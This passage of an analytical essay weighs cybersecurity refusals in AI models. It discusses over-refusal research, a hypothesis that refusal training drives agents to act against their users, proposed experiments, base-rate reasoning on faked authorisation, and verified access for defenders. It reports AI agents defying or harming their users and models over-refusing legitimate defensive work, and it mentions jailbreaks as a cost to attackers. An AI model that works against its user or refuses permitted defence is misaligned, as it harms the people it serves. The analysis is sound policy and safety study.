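This hypothesis is drawn from one incident. Some findings about over-refusal fit the milder part of the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues showed how training on harmful requests can push a model towards refusing harmless ones that resemble them, and the students' experience with authorisation looks a little like suspicion of the user. But neither finding shows a model going from refusing a user to working against one. An agent can also defy its user because it misunderstood the task or pursued its goal too single-mindedly. Campos points out that recent incidents cluster around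 cybersecurity, but that could equally be because cybersecurity tasks give a model the tools to do damage and often involve breaking into something. The intruder at Hugging Face caused its damage with its refusals turned down, so weakening safeguards is clearly not enough by itself to solve the problem.

Campos asks for experiments before anyone acts on the idea, and proposes three:

- Write prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measure how often the model acts against its user. He predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject.
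- Have OpenAI and Anthropic estimate what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved their models. Either company could double its own figure for a rough total. If closed models account for more than half, he would remove the cybersecurity safeguards built into the models.
- Compare versions of a model with different amounts of refusal training, each behind content filters of different strictness, to see which kind of safeguard changes behaviour more.

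Comparing versions is the most useful of these, because it varies the supposed cause directly. It could also inform the choice between training the model to refuse and putting a classifier outside it. Campos expects classifiers to do less harm, but tentatively suspects they could still have some effect, because a triggered filter ends the agent's run. The test with graded prompts would also need a model without misuse training as a control. If misbehaviour rises near cybersecurity in that model too, the safeguards aren't the cause.

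The 50% rule is harder to defend. Suppose attackers carry out 100 serious attacks and use closed models in 60 of them. Under Campos's rule, developers should then remove the safeguards. But if the safeguards had prevented another 200 attacks, removing them would triple the total. A developer needs to know how many attacks the safeguards prevent, and the share of completed attacks that used closed models doesn't measure that.

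Campos's best guess for now is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end a run, and help companies adopt AI for defence. He would keep the classifiers for biology but remove the trained refusals. He accepts that unskilled attackers would gain from this. On present evidence, the experiments seem well worth running, but removing the safeguards seems premature.

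### The case for refusing anyway

Safeguards hinder attackers unless a model without them is just as good. Critics often say that safeguards make no difference to attackers, who can use a model that doesn't refuse. But if that model is worse, an attacker has to accept the weaker model, pay for the hardware to run it, or spend time on jailbreaks and risk losing the account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted malicious operations, including cyberattacks, between December 2025 and August 2026, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the attackers were using its own service.

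Bianco's account gives some support to both sides. He writes that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, so the bans had an effect but didn't stop the groups. He also thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. As that gap shrinks, a refusal hinders an attacker less, but it hinders a defender who can't switch models just as much as before.

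Safeguards probably matter most against unskilled attackers, who can't strip the refusals from a model or run a large one themselves. There are many such people, and a hosted model without safeguards would be the easiest tool for them to use.

The best argument for the refusals at Hugging Face is that intent is easy to fake. An attacker whose exploit has failed could send the same log and ask what went wrong. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team," so a model that lifted its restrictions in response would have no safeguard against attackers.

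Treating a claim of authorisation as a warning sign can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that 20% of attackers claim authorisation but only 5% of defenders do. About four in 1,000 requests that include the claim are then malicious, which is four times the usual rate, but almost everyone making the claim is still honest. Whether that risk justifies a refusal depends, as in biology, on how the harm from helping an attacker compares with the harm from refusing honest users. In security, wrongly refusing a request may itself reduce safety.

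The risk also depends on what the user asks for. Explaining what a recorded command did tells the attacker who wrote it little, while writing a new exploit could help any attacker. A classifier that distinguished between these requests could have allowed much of Hugging Face's analysis, but it couldn't have safely allowed all of it, because a different attacker might use an explanation to copy the technique.

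### Verified access for defenders

Reasoning about intent, as Campbell and colleagues want models to do, can't recover information that the text of a request doesn't contain. They also note that in real security work, an auditor can check authorisation. A provider that verifies its users in advance has that information, so it can distinguish between users whose requests look the same. OpenAI's program offers this kind of verification to defenders, and verified access offers it to biologists. Verification answers the objection about faked intent without giving everyone the same help.

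But verification has to change how the safeguards behave. The results from the student competition suggest that a model might refuse more if the provider only adds a line to the system prompt saying the user is an authorised defender. The provider has to loosen the classifier for that account or supply a model trained to refuse less.

Hugging Face got its place in OpenAI's program after the breach. A company that first applies during an attack has to prove its identity while responding to it. Verifying defenders has the same drawbacks as verifying biologists, such as the burden on small organisations and the risk of stolen accounts.

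Defenders would also have to send the evidence to someone else, and an attack log can contain working passwords and customers' data. Hugging Face was glad to keep its log on its own systems. If the team had analysed the log with OpenAI's models, it would have given the evidence to the company whose own test had caused the breach, when neither company knew this.

Defenders can also lose access to a model altogether. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that when the export controls took Fable 5 out of use in June, about 100 security leaders protested that this disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2 filled the gap. They objected to the ban, not to refusals, but the ban would also have cut off verified defenders who relied on the model.

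Hugging Face advises teams to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an attack. This makes sense for teams that can afford the hardware and staff, even if they also have verified access to hosted models, because they can use their own model if a hosted one refuses a request or goes down. Teams that can't afford this depend on hosted models, so how quickly a provider can verify their identity matters a great deal.
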